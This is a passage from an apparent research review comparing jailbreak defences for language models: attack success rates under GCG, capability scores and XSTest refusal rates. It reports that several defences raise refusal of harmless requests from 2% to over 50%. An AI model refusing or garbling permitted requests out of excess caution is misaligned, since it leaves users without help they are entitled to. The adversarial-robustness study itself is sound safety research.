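| *MixAT* | CAT | 47.5 → 7.5% | 60.8 → 58.0 | 2.0 → 51.6% (XSTest) |
| *MixAT* | MixAT | 47.5 → 22.5% | 60.8 → 59.1 | 2.0 → 60.0% (XSTest) |
| *MixAT* | MixAT with GCG strings | 47.5 → 2.5% | 60.8 → 58.5 | 2.0 → 52.4% (XSTest) |
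| Simko and colleagues | Circuit breakers | 31.3 → 2.9% | 63.7 → 63.6 | Not in the main results |
| Simko and colleagues | Triplet | 31.3 → 0.0% | 63.7 → 63.9 | Not in the main results |
| Simko and colleagues | Triplet with mined negatives | 31.3 → 0.0% | 63.7 → 63.4 | Not in the main results |

The representation-based methods have better figures, but GCG was a weaker attack in the tests by Simko and colleagues, where it also succeeded less often against the undefended model. The refusal rates are not comparable either, because XSTest contains requests that a cautious model might mistake for harmful ones, while most requests from real users carry no such risk. XSTest was also part of the training data for circuit breakers, so it is not a neutral test of that defence.

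MMLU scores changed little under any defence and did not reflect a large loss in conversational ability. MixAT lowered Llama 3's MT-Bench score from 73.3 to 55.6, and CAT lowered it to 65.7. The table's MMLU scores for these models come from tests without the chat format, a practice Xhonneux and colleagues had criticised. MMLU scores with the chat format did not show the loss either. The original Llama 3 scored 57.6, CAT 59.9 and MixAT 59.3.

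Simko and colleagues warn that their models may answer a harmless request incoherently if they mistake it for a harmful one. Their ability tests cannot measure how often this happens, because school-level mathematics and general-knowledge questions rarely resemble harmful requests. Running the triplet models on XSTest would be an easy way to find out.
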